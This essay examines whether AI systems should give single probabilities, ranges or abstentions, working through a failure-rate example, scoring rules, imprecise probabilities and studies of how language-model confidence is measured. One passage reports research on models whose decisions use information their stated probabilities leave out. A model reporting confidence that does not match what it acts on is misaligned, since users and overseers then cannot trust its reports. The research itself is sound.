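# Should AI systems report ranges of probability, or abstain, instead of always giving a single number?

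## What it means to leave a belief without a single number

When asked how likely an event is, an AI system will usually answer with one number. It could also give a range of numbers, assign support to groups of possible answers without dividing that support among the answers in each group, or decline to answer. Statisticians, philosophers and engineers worked out versions of all these options before language models existed. They disagree about whether one number can convey everything a forecaster should report about an uncertain claim.

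Suppose a factory has run 1,000 components of one type for a year, and 200 of them failed. An engineer puts the chance that the next one will fail within a year at 20%. The factory has tested only eight components of a newer type, one of which failed, and the engineer again says 20%. The second estimate rests on far less evidence, but a customer who hears only "20%" for each type cannot tell that.

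### Credence, calibration and scoring

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, usually expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A point probability is a credence given as one exact number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the standard view, that a rational believer has a point probability for every claim it considers, and then covers criticisms of it. The entry raises the question of what would make 0.75 the right credence that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080, rather than 0.75001 or 0.7497. Anyone who thinks nothing would is open to the idea of a credence gap, a state of belief that no single number represents.

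The usual test of point probabilities is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that if a model attaches a confidence of 0.45 to many answers, about 45 in every 100 should be correct. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, ran an early check of this kind on 85 forecasts of rain. When the forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained half the time, and when they gave it less than 20%, it rained 7% of the time. The forecasts were informative, but the high ones were much too high.

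A forecaster who gives a town's average frequency of rain as the forecast every day will be calibrated but not very useful. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore pair calibration with sharpness, meaning how concentrated the forecasts are. A scoring rule measures both at once by assigning a number to a forecast and its outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

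Brier's score is the best-known example. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, subtract the forecast, and square the result; lower is better. A forecaster who believes *p* and reports *q* then expects a penalty of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

In the average penalty, the report *q* appears only in (*q* − *p*)², which is zero when the forecaster reports their credence *p*. With a credence of 0.2, the average penalty is 0.16 for an honest report, 0.17 for a report of 0.1, and 0.25 for a report of 0.5. (Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his original score runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.) Brier wanted to stop forecasters from adjusting their forecasts to get better scores.

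Neither tool distinguishes the engineer's two claims. A calibration check puts both in the same 20% group, and the engineer expects a penalty of about 0.16 on either. If an AI system only had to forecast the next component and be scored on that forecast, a single number would be enough.

### One failure in eight

The engineer's figure for the new type comes from a rule in Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902, translated from a French work of 1814). When the probability of an event is unknown, Laplace wrote, we may suppose it equal to any value from zero to one. We then weight each value by how probable it makes the observations, and the weighted average is the probability that the event happens next time. For an event that has happened *n* times in a row, the average is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After *s* failures in *n* trials, the same reasoning gives a probability of (*s*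 + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next trial fails.

One failure in eight therefore gives (1 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.2, and 200 failures in 1,000 give 201/1,002, or about 0.2006. Laplace's rule suits someone who knows only the counts. Laplace applied it to five thousand years of sunrises and got odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise again. He added that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons.

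| | 1 failure in 8 | 200 failures in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed failure rate | 0.125 | 0.200 |
| Laplace's rule, next component | 0.200 | 0.2006 |
| The same after one more failure | 0.273 | 0.2014 |
| The same after one more survival | 0.182 | 0.2004 |
| Chance that the next two both fail | 0.055 | 0.040 |
| Standard deviation of the second-order probability | 0.12 | 0.013 |

With eight trials, much of the answer comes from the starting assumption. The rule works as if the factory had seen one extra failure and one extra survival, which raises the figure from 12.5% to 20%. The same addition barely changes the figure for the large sample. New evidence also moves the small-sample figure much further. The two types also differ in predictions about more than one component, because if the first component of the new type fails, that is a reason to expect the second to fail too.

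The table's last row records the difference while still using exact numbers. A second-order probability is a precise probability distribution over what the right probability is. Laplace's assumption and the eight trials together produce the distribution called Beta(2,8), which has a mean of 0.2, a standard deviation of about 0.12, and 95% of its weight between roughly 0.03 and 0.48. For the large sample, 95% of the weight lies between about 0.18 and 0.23. An engineer who holds Beta(2,8) still has an exact credence that the next component will fail, which is the mean, and so has no credence gap. Any less exact proposal therefore has to improve on second-order probability.

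Proposals less exact than a single number come in three kinds. A credal set contains every probability distribution that a believer considers compatible with the evidence, so it gives each claim a range from a lower to an upper probability. A belief function measures how much the evidence supports a claim outright. It puts weights on sets of possibilities, so some weight can stay on "fails or survives" without being divided between the two. Abstention means declining to answer or passing the question to someone else. Under selective prediction, a model answers only when a measure of its confidence passes a threshold.

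### What a system holds, says and does

A system that reports 20% may not hold a credence of 20%, and it may not act on 20% either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a belief from the elicitation of that belief and from the believer's own access to it. This distinction matters more for machines than for people. Developers could train a model with an exact internal credence to report "10% to 30%" out of caution, and a model in a state that no number represents could report "20%" because the output format allows only one number. In either case, the factory still has to decide whether to fit the component. A range in the output therefore doesn't prove that the underlying belief lacks a single number, and an argument that rational believers may have such beliefs doesn't settle what an AI system should report.

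Calibration does not show whether a report is sincere. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish measuring a model's credences from eliciting well-calibrated numbers, since a model could produce such numbers by imitating a well-calibrated person. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, add that a decision maker can sincerely hold badly calibrated beliefs. They asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the decision helps predict the true diagnosis even after accounting for the stated probability, the model used information that its report left out. They found such omissions, though only small ones in the strongest models.

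### Where to read a model's confidence

Researchers try to measure a language model's confidence in four ways. Keeling and Street illustrate three of them with the claim that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*. The first uses the probability that a model assigns to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Researchers ask the model whether the claim is true or false and look at the probability it assigns to "True". The second is to ask "Who directed *Fight Club*?" many times and count the answers. If 95 in 100 are "David Fincher", that suggests a credence near 95%, while 40, with the rest split between Quentin Tarantino and Sofia Coppola, suggests about 40%. The third is to ask the model how confident it is and take the number it states.

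In the component example, counting a model's answers can misrepresent its credence. A model that always gives its best guess will answer "it will survive" 100 times out of 100, even if its credence in failure is 20%.

The remaining place to look is the system's choices or bets. Suppose a bet gains *r* points if an event occurs and loses one point if it does not. For someone who cares only about the average gain, the bet is worth taking when the probability of the event exceeds 1/(*r* + 1). A system with a credence of 0.2 in failure should therefore accept a bet on failure at nine to one, refuse it at two to one, and be indifferent at four to one. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts an event at 60% but rejects a bet on it at two to one, even though any probability above a third should be enough to accept. Risk aversion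 could explain the refusal, so the mismatch alone does not show that the stated 60% was insincere.

They tested how common such mismatches are by collecting 16 reports and decisions from each model on each of 500 cases in three fields, including kidney disease screening. They then tested whether a single inferred degree of belief per case could predict the responses they had held back. It predicted both reports and decisions well for the most capable models but less well for weaker ones, whose choices also shifted when the researchers presented the same decision as a bet instead of a probability threshold.

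The other readouts can also disagree. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and then choose between giving the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". In the four models that Kumaran ran without step-by-step reasoning, stated confidence generally predicted that later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, stated confidence scored 0.51 to 0.68 at separating right answers from wrong ones, while token probabilities scored 0.62 to 0.80.

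That result does not make token probabilities the better readout in general, because published comparisons conflict. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that which readout does better can depend on how they are compared, even when the answers stay the same. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence from GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models was often slightly better calibrated than their token probabilities. Many of the stated figures were multiples of 5%, compared with fewer than 1% of the token probabilities. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people tend to take round numbers as approximate and numbers like 52% as exact. A stated "20%" may therefore sound approximate, but it will sound equally approximate for both types of component.

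### Ignorance and indifference

A single number, however it is obtained, cannot show why two possibilities came out equally likely. *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, with England and Wales, who hosted it together, among the options. Suppose two models each assign England and Wales the same probability, so that their point probabilities are identical. If they give ranges instead, Model A's are wide because it is ignorant, in that it lacks the information to favour either answer. Model B is close to indifferent and gives narrow ranges, since it has grounds for treating the two as equally plausible.

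Yang and colleagues call the uncertainty that belongs to the question itself first-order, and put everything else under second-order uncertainty. Carried over to the factory, even an engineer who knew the exact failure rate could not say whether the next component would fail, and that much is first-order. Doubt about the rate is second-order, and a thousand trials remove nearly all of it. (Their second-order uncertainty shows up as a range, so it is not the same thing as a second-order probability.)

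The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Mark Kaplan, who similarly distinguishes indifference from indecision. Someone who is indifferent between two options has determined that they are equally good, which someone who is undecided has not. If a person is offered matching bets on England and Wales, adding a cent to the England prize can show which state they are in. An indifferent person will then prefer the England bet, while an undecided person may still have no preference.

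None of this yet counts against precise probabilities, because a second-order probability can also represent ignorance, as a flat distribution, and indifference, as a narrow peak at one half. But when its holder bets, only the mean matters, so the extra cent decides the choice in both cases. The dispute is therefore over whether it can be reasonable to stay undecided after the cent is added.

### Allowing a gap and requiring one

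The modest claim is that a believer may have a credence gap. On that view, the engineer with eight trials can have no exact credence or settle on 0.2 without making a mistake. The stronger claim is that evidence sometimes requires a gap, so that 0.2 would be an error. Kaplan defends the stronger claim for some cases, arguing that a person with an exact probability for every hypothesis is "not giving evidence its due". He still accepts exact credences where the evidence is good enough, as it nearly is for a coin of known bias.

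The two claims call for different AI designs. If gaps are only permissible, developers need only let a system report a range when it has one. If gaps are sometimes obligatory, developers should also train systems not to give exact numbers on thin evidence, and that requirement needs a much stronger argument. Defenders of point probabilities grant that real believers often lack them, but attribute this to limited computing power and self-knowledge. Their opponents think that even a believer without those limits could lack an exact credence when the evidence is poor. If the defenders are right, a more powerful system could settle on a number for the new component from the same eight trials, but if their opponents are right, it might have to wait for more components.

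## Whether evidence can fail to support any single probability

The three-step argument for obligatory credence gaps rests on the quality of the evidence, so it should apply even to a flawless reasoner.

1. A credence should match the evidence and be no more definite than the evidence is.
2. Some evidence favours no exact probability over its near neighbours.
3. On that evidence every exact probability is too definite, so a believer should hold something less exact, such as a range.

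Hardly anyone objects to matching belief to evidence. People disagree about whether evidence can fail to support any single probability, and whether a range matches such evidence better than a single number does.

### Toothpaste and a jellyfish

The standard example of evidence that seems to support no single probability comes from Elga (2010), *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, which rejects the argument based on it. A stranger approaches you in the street and pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Elga considers 54%, 91% and 18% as probabilities that the next object will also be toothpaste, and none seems better founded than the others. A range such as 10% to 80% seems more natural.

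Thin evidence can still support a single probability. Elga points out that we know almost nothing about whether the number of births in 1984 was even, yet a credence very close to 50% is plainly right. In that case there are only two possibilities, and we have no reason to favor either. We have no similarly neat way to divide up the possible contents of the bag, and no statistics on what such strangers carry.

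Defenders of gaps disagree about how much real evidence is like the bag, according to Carr (2019) in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*. Most of them assume that evidence is imprecise whenever it leaves the objective chance of an event open, which covers almost every real question. Others call evidence imprecise only in harder cases, such as a trial in which both sides have argued in detail and well, or a question on which experts disagree after seeing the same data. An AI system built on the broad definition would hardly ever give an exact probability, while one built on the narrow definition could give exact figures for most everyday forecasts and withhold one for the disputed trial.

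### Why more computing power would not help

The idea is much older than the jellyfish example. In a line Elga quotes, the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" for matters such as the price of copper twenty years ahead or the obsolescence of a new invention. Keynes thought of probability as a logical relation between propositions, and held that some pairs of probabilities cannot be ranked, let alone measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* adds that it is unclear whether Keynes would have accepted ranges as a way to represent such probabilities.

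Later writers argued that people should sometimes not hold a single probability. The philosopher Isaac Levi wrote that a refusal to give a number may come from "a very clear and cool judgment" that any number would be arbitrary, rather than from confusion about one's own opinions. Peter Walley, whose 1991 book set out the mathematics of probability ranges, thought that beliefs should be indeterminate when there is little evidence, and called lack of evidence the most important source of imprecision. He also wrote that no amount of clever reasoning will extract a most probable hypothesis from information that does not contain one. The philosopher James Joyce calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

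Mark Kaplan thinks exact credences are the wrong ideal when the evidence is poor. His objection is not just that people fall short of exactness, since it could still be worth aiming at if human limitations were the only obstacle. He also warns against reading much into forced answers. Someone who is made to name a probability and says 0.8 does not gain a reason for 0.8 by answering. The same warning applies to a language model whose output format allows only one number.

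All these writers agree on the point that matters most for very capable AI. As Elga puts it for them, a reasoner with exactly your evidence about the bag would still seem to go wrong if it settled on a very precise number, however many computers and brain upgrades it had. If that is right, the argument does not weaken as AI systems improve. A system that could prove hard theorems in seconds would be in the same position as a passer-by if both had seen only two tubes of toothpaste and a jellyfish.

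Elga concludes that perfectly rational believers always have exact credences, because no rule for choosing with ranges gives acceptable results for a certain pair of bets. But his conclusion allows two rational believers to hold different exact credences on the same evidence, so one AI system might report 18% and another 54%, and neither would be mistaken. A user who saw only one of these answers could not tell that the evidence permitted the other.

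### The small-improvement test

If a credence gap is a real state and not just a tie, it ought to show up in behaviour. The extra cent on the England bet tested this, since a small improvement breaks a tie but may not close a gap. We can put numbers on this with the example of the factory's component.

Suppose the engineer from the factory can choose one of two tickets. One pays $100 if the next component of the new type fails. The other pays $100 on a lottery draw with a known 20% chance. If the engineer's credence in failure is exactly 0.2, both tickets are worth $20 to the engineer. If the prize on the component ticket rises to $101, that ticket is worth $20.20, so the engineer should take it.

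Now suppose the engineer's credence is no more exact than 10% to 30%. The improved ticket is worth anything from $10.10 to $30.30, depending on which probability in the range one uses, and the lottery ticket is still worth $20, so the extra dollar doesn't settle which is better. If the engineer ranks the tickets only when every probability in the range gives the same ranking, the component ticket is better only if its prize is above $200, and the lottery ticket is better only if that prize is below about $67.

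One reply comes from behaviourism, the view that claims about preferences should reduce to claims about choices. The engineer has to take one of the tickets, and whichever it is can count as the preferred one. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this misses a difference in behaviour. If two options are tied, a small improvement to one settles the choice, but it doesn't if there is a gap in the person's preferences between them. This difference only shows over a series of choices.

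A more awkward possibility is that the engineer has an exact credence but cannot see it clearly, and so might hesitate over the improved ticket too. A long enough series of choices should again help, since someone with a hidden credence of 0.23 would tend to choose as if the probability were 0.23, whatever the prizes. Randomness in language models' outputs adds a further problem. A model that picks the component ticket 50 times in 100 at a prize of $100 and 51 times at $101 may have a gap, or may have an exact credence and make noisy choices.

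Even a clean result would show only that a gap exists, not that it is reasonable. Someone who thinks rational credences are always exact will say that an engineer who isn't swayed by an extra dollar is making a mistake.

### Symmetry and the case for 50%

The most direct objection is that evidence always supports some single probability. Carr describes a coin of unknown bias from a factory that can make coins of any bias. You have no more reason to expect heads than tails, so 50% seems right. This reasoning applies the principle of indifference, which is to divide your credence equally among possibilities when you have no more reason to believe one than another. The philosopher Roger White has defended the principle. Joyce rejects it for this coin and recommends the full range of chances that your evidence leaves open, which may be the vacuous range from 0 to 1.

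Carr suspects that most people who had to bet on the coin would bet as though their credence were 50%. Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher otherwise sympathetic to ranges, also disagreed with Kaplan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey would spread credence evenly over the possibilities in such a case and regard the result as an exact description of uncertainty.

The principle of indifference assigns different probabilities depending on how one describes the possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from climate science. The time that ice stays in a cloud is inversely related to the speed at which it falls, and the two describe essentially the same thing. Someone ignorant of one would seem to be equally ignorant of the other, so indifference should apply to both. But if you treat equal intervals of time as equally likely, you cannot also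 treat equal intervals of speed as equally likely.

The factory's new component has the same problem. Laplace's rule starts by treating all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. An engineer could instead start with the chance that two components both fail, and treat all its values as equally likely. That chance is the square of the failure rate, so anyone who knows one can work out the other. Another engineer could do the same with the chance that both survive.

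| What the engineer treats as uniformly uncertain | Chance of failure before any trials | After 1 failure in 8 | After 200 failures in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one component fails | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.2006 |
| Chance that two both fail | 0.667 | 0.273 | 0.2014 |
| Chance that two both survive | 0.333 | 0.182 | 0.2004 |

The choice makes no practical difference for the older type, but it moves the answer for the new type from 18% to 27%, and the eight trials don't determine where to start. The failure rate is arguably the most natural of the three quantities, and I think most statisticians would start there or close to it, but that judgement doesn't come from the trials.

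A single probability is easier to justify for the coin than for the component. Heads and tails are interchangeable, so any starting assumption that treats them alike gives 50% for the next toss. White's position is strong for that question but much weaker for others about the same coin. Joyce asks for the chance of fewer than 17 heads in the next 100 tosses. If every bias is equally likely, so is every number of heads from 0 to 100, and the answer is 17/101, or about 16.8%. That is 1/606 more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce doubts that anyone knows enough about the coin to call it a mistake to prefer the bet on the die.

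Symmetry between heads and tails does not justify the answer of 16.8%. Someone who thought that the factory makes only two-headed and two-tailed coins, in equal numbers, would also say 50% for the next toss, but would say 50% for fewer than 17 heads. Someone certain that the coin was fair would put the chance of so few heads at less than one in a billion. Both treat heads and tails alike, as does the person who answers 16.8%. So symmetry can settle some probabilities when the evidence is poor, but not all, and someone who must have an exact probability for everything needs another basis for the rest.

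### Why should a range have exact ends?

If no evidence picks out 44% for the toothpaste, it is hard to see what evidence could pick out a range from 20% to 80%. The range was meant to avoid an arbitrary number, but both of its endpoints are arbitrary. Carr asks why the top should be 80% and not 80.001%.

A defender of ranges might answer that several ranges are acceptable. But then a defender of exact credences can say the same of exact numbers, and the argument against exactness no longer works. Another answer is to avoid arbitrary endpoints by using the range from 0 to 1 whenever the objective chance is unknown. But Carr points out that we rarely know the objective chance of anything we are uncertain about, so nearly all our uncertain beliefs would have that range, and we could hardly ever be more confident of one hypothesis than of another.

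The same worry leads to a regress. If ranges need fuzzy ends, perhaps we need a set of ranges, and then a set of those sets. The philosopher Jon Williamson calls this the "uncertainty escalator" and would stop at a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends stopping at ranges, for practical reasons. It compares the choice to physics, where you have to include the moon when you calculate the tides but not the path of a cannonball, and can leave Venus out of both. On this view, a range captures suspended judgement, and further layers add more trouble than benefit.

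This seems a good reason to allow ranges, but not to require them. Kaplan claimed that an exact credence on thin evidence is an error, but choosing a model for convenience does not show that everyone who uses the simpler model is making an error.

Walley's more useful reply is that a range can be an incomplete description of what someone believes. An engineer who says "at least 10% and at most 30%" is then committed to those two limits, but they need not be the tightest limits the engineer would accept. Walley concedes that a complete description would require distinctions as fine as those an exact credence needs. An incomplete description is often enough for an AI system's reports. A range that is slightly too wide gives the factory less information than it could have had, but that is a smaller fault than reporting something the evidence does not support.

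### Uncertainty about which credence is right

The remaining way to answer the objection about exact ends is to blur them, so that probabilities near the middle of the range count for more and those near the ends count for less. Carr thinks this undermines the case for ranges. Joyce describes the members of a credal set as probabilities that the believer takes to be compatible with the evidence. If compatibility comes in degrees, the weights look like the believer's own credences about which probabilities the evidence supports, and those credences can be exact.

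Carr therefore proposes that unclear evidence should make you unsure what to believe, and that you can be unsure of this while holding an exact credence. You may be uncertain in three ways. You may not know the objective chance, as with the coin of unknown bias. You may not know your own credence, because introspection is poor. Or you may not know which credence your evidence supports, and Carr thinks the jellyfish example illustrates this third kind of uncertainty.

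Carr declines to say which exact credence you should have about the toothpaste, and thinks it would be inconsistent to say, because the proposal is that the evidence leaves this unclear. There may be exactly one correct number but no fact that settles which it is. Carr compares this to promising someone £100 for wearing neon yellow trousers. If the trousers are a borderline shade, it may be indeterminate whether you owe the money, but it doesn't follow that you ought to pay in some indeterminate way, perhaps by hiding the money near the person.

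Defenders of gaps say that an exact credence is still too informative. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson compare it to reading 4:03 on a digital clock and believing that the time is 4:03 and 36 seconds. Carr replies that the exact information is about the believer's state of mind, and sees nothing irrational in having an exact state of mind. For example, someone can have a credence of 0.5 in heads while believing that the coin is probably not fair.

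I find this persuasive about holding a credence but less so about reporting one. A user who asks an AI system about the next component wants to learn about the component, and if the system says only "20%", the user will take that figure as a summary of the evidence. On Carr's account, the system also assigns credences to whether its evidence supports 20%, and the figure alone omits them. So even someone who thinks rational credences are always exact has a reason to want AI systems to report more than a single number.

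### Second-order probability as a rival

The natural addition to a single probability is a second-order probability. As the example of the two component types showed, it keeps exact numbers and still records how much evidence supports them. It also records how easily a credence will change. After three heads in a row, someone who began by treating all biases of the mystery coin as equally likely should raise their credence in heads from 50% to 80%, while someone certain that the coin is fair should stay at 50%.

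A second-order probability can convey more than a plain range. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, imagine three tennis matches. In the first, you know that the players are evenly matched; in the second, you have never heard of either player; and in the third, you know that one player is far better but not which one. A graph of how reliable each possible probability seems would have a sharp peak at 50% for the first match, be spread out for the second, and be U-shaped for the third. (Gärdenfors and Sahlin used ratings of reliability, but a second-order probability could have the same shapes.) A range from near 0 to near 1 would be a fair report for both the second and third matches, but it would leave out something important you know about the third. Carr similarly complains that a range separates possible chances from impossible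 ones but doesn't show which of the possible ones are likely.

Second-order probabilities do not do what Kaplan and Levi wanted, because anyone who bets on the average is back to using a single probability. People could use the distribution differently when making choices, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this departs from the standard theory as much as credal sets do.

If eight trials cannot justify choosing 20% over 18% or 27%, they cannot justify choosing a particular distribution either. Giving the three starting assumptions in the table above equal probability before the trials brings the answer back to exactly 20%, because the second and third assumptions cancel out. But equal weight is one choice among many, and any argument for it would be another appeal to indifference. A second-order probability tells the reader more than a single number does, and it can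 let the reader question the judgement that went into that number, but it does not remove that judgement.

### Against always going with a best guess

In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni restated the case that evidence can fail to support any single probability, focusing on altruistic decisions about the distant future. One example was whether a pause in AI development would lower the risk of a global catastrophe. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, but it might also help developers who ignored it. Someone who has thought hard about this might be unable to narrow the probability beyond a range, say 45% to 65%. If pressed, they might say that a pause would probably help. DiGiovanni thinks we should not mistake this answer, given under pressure, for what they believe.

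DiGiovanni admits that the ends of the range are somewhat arbitrary, since any formal model of a vague state has to draw lines that the state itself does not contain. But DiGiovanni argues that picking a single number requires a further arbitrary choice, because one must weigh conflicting reasons in a particular way with no principle to support that weighing. On this account, avoiding that further choice is reason enough to prefer a range.

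Critics questioned whether the two can be kept apart. Even the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow depends on a preference for simple hypotheses that no evidence can fully justify. A hunch about an AI pause may be a much weaker judgement of the same sort. If so, it is unclear when a judgement becomes too weak to use. DiGiovanni accepted that there is no sharp cutoff, and proposed ranges that narrow as the evidence and the relevant principles become stronger. This is sensible advice, but it includes no rule for how wide a range should be. The argument therefore seems stronger as a defence of declining to give a number than as a criticism of giving one.

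Another reply is that skilled forecasters give exact probabilities for one-off political events and do clearly better than chance, so their judgement contains information even where the evidence is unclear. DiGiovanni grants this, but answers that it does not show that every extra decimal place is informative, or that the same skill extends to events centuries away. Part of this disagreement could be tested by rounding the probabilities given by a forecaster or an AI system and measuring how much worse they score. The test requires enough questions that resolve within a reasonable time, which excludes the ones DiGiovanni cares about most.

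Some critics also object that a range throws away the best guess. Someone whose best guess is 37% can say so and warn that an hour's thought might double or halve it. DiGiovanni would answer that some people have no best guess, only a number they would produce if someone insisted. An AI system can produce a number for almost anything, so it is hard to tell from the number alone whether it is a best guess or just what the system produced when pressed.

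The argument remains contested. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that a competition for critiques of cluelessness drew 76 essays. Cluelessness is the idea that we cannot tell which actions do the most good in the long run. The judges gave first prize to Elliott Thornley and decided not to award an additional prize of up to $50,000. Since DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, that decision is weak evidence about who is right.

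### Limits of the reasoner and limits of the evidence

How far any of this applies to future AI depends on what causes the gap. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield holds that evidence always supports an exact credence, but that people need not have one because working it out can be too hard for them. If she is right about every case, gaps should shrink as AI systems become more capable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Schoenfield has shown only that some gaps arise this way.

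Chess clearly illustrates a limit of the reasoner. *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026) describes a player who thinks that taking a pawn with the bishop is the best move, and has not noticed that a pinned knight makes it a blunder. Everything needed to see this is on the board. A chess engine can look further ahead, estimate the chance that more searching would overturn its evaluation, and stop once that chance is low enough. The essay suggests that in other decisions, too, one can become confident in a verdict if new considerations that reverse it become rare, although this confidence is only as good as the model behind it.

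The bag is different because thinking longer about two tubes of toothpaste and a jellyfish does not reveal what else is inside. The component is different too, because a pocket calculator can work out all three answers in the table and a supercomputer would get the same ones. The engineer lacks a reason to prefer one starting assumption over the others.

Solomonoff induction is the best-known attempt to say how an ideal reasoner could find a single probability. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that prints out the observations, and gives more weight to shorter programs. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton point out that, for any finite set of observations, someone can devise a language in which a bizarre hypothesis, such as that all emeralds will turn blue tomorrow, has a short program. Critics answer that one should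 fix the language before seeing the data, and that a bizarre language takes a long program to define in an ordinary one. This deals with the most contrived cases but still leaves several reasonable languages, and extra computing power does not help to choose between them.

However, AI progress can change the evidence. A system trained on broad data might have information on how often similar parts from the same manufacturer fail, so its evidence would include more than the eight trials. It could also design a quicker test or ask the factory to run more tests. In Elga's example, it might recognise a conjuring act. None of this helps with facts that nobody has recorded or can yet observe, such as whether a new invention will become obsolete within twenty years.

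Holding the evidence fixed and giving the system more time to think can help show which limit applies. If its answers were scattered because it had not finished reasoning, they should converge. If they still depend on the starting assumption, lack of thinking time is not the problem. The test is not conclusive, because answers can also converge out of habit. A model that had learned Laplace's rule in training would give 20% for the new component every time, however long it thought.

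## Sets of probabilities and how they respond to evidence

The engineer with eight trials could keep many starting assumptions about the failure rate instead of choosing one, work out what each implies after the trials, and report the range of results. The engineer's beliefs then form a credal set, with one distribution for each assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce compares such a set to a committee whose members each have an exact opinion on everything.

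### Why the set holds more than the range

The lower probability of a claim is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The member that gives failure the highest probability gives survival the lowest, so the upper probability of failure is one minus the lower probability of survival. For example, if the probability of failure ranges from 0.1 to 0.3, the probability of survival ranges from 0.7 to 0.9.

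When evidence arrives, the standard rule is to condition every member of the set on it. A member's new probability for the claim is its probability that the claim and the evidence are both true, divided by its probability for the evidence. The rule excludes members that assign the evidence zero probability. The new lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest results.

For a coin of unknown bias, the probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1, and so does the probability of tails. Every member of the set makes the two add up to 1, but the ranges alone would allow both to be 0.9. A ticket that pays $1 on heads and another that pays $1 on tails are therefore worth exactly $1 together, while the ranges alone would allow any total from $0 to $2.

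The economist Daniel Ellsberg's urn is a less extreme case. It holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a blue marble ranges from 0 to 2/3, as does the probability of drawing a yellow one, but the probability of drawing one or the other is exactly 2/3.

Ranges can also come from exact probabilities. Suppose two components of the older type each have a 20% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 4%. If the engineer doesn't know whether a shared cause links them, that chance could be anywhere from 0%, if they never fail together, to 20%, if they always do.

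Two different sets can produce the same ranges. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, compare a set with only two members, which put the probability of heads at 1/4 and 3/4, with a set that also contains every probability in between. Levi argued that a credal set should include every weighted average of its members. But averaging can lose a judgment that all the members share, such as that two events are independent. Suppose one expert gives each of two components a 1/3 chance of failing, another gives each a 2/3 chance, and both experts consider the failures independent. The equal-weight average of their opinions gives each component a 1/2 chance of failing, so independence would require a 1/4 chance that both fail, but the average puts that chance at 5/18.

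### A range for the new component

The engineer needs a particular credal set to calculate a range for the component. In 1996 Walley proposed one, the imprecise Dirichlet model, for problems with no prior information. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, quotes Walley's example of a closed bag of coloured marbles. Someone draws a blue marble, then green, blue, blue, green and red, and wants to know the probability of red on a later draw.

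A Dirichlet distribution is a second-order probability over the share of each colour in the bag. With only two outcomes it is a Beta distribution, like the one that Laplace's rule gave the engineer. Two numbers describe it. The first, *t*, is the probability of failure before any trials. The second, *s*, is the weight of that starting opinion, measured in trials. After *n* failures in *N* trials, the probability that the next component fails is

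(*n* + *st*)/(*N* + *s*).

Laplace's rule is the case with *s* = 2 and *t* = 1/2. Walley's model fixes *s* but includes every *t* between 0 and 1, so the range runs from *n*/(*N* + *s*) to (*n* + *s*)/(*N* + *s*).

In effect, the engineer adds *s* imaginary trials with unknown results. Counting them all as survivals gives the lower end of the range, and counting them all as failures gives the upper end. With *s* = 2, one failure in eight trials gives a range of 1/10 to 3/10. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary survival and one imaginary failure, so its 20% is the midpoint.

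| Walley's model with *s* = 2 | 1 failure in 8 | 200 failures in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Next component fails, before any trials | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Next component fails, after the trials | 0.100 to 0.300 | 0.1996 to 0.2016 |
| The same after one more failure | 0.182 to 0.364 | 0.2004 to 0.2024 |
| The same after one more survival | 0.091 to 0.273 | 0.1994 to 0.2014 |
| Next two both fail | 0.018 to 0.109 | 0.0400 to 0.0408 |

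The customer who heard "20%" for both types would now hear "10% to 30%" for one and "about 20%" for the other.

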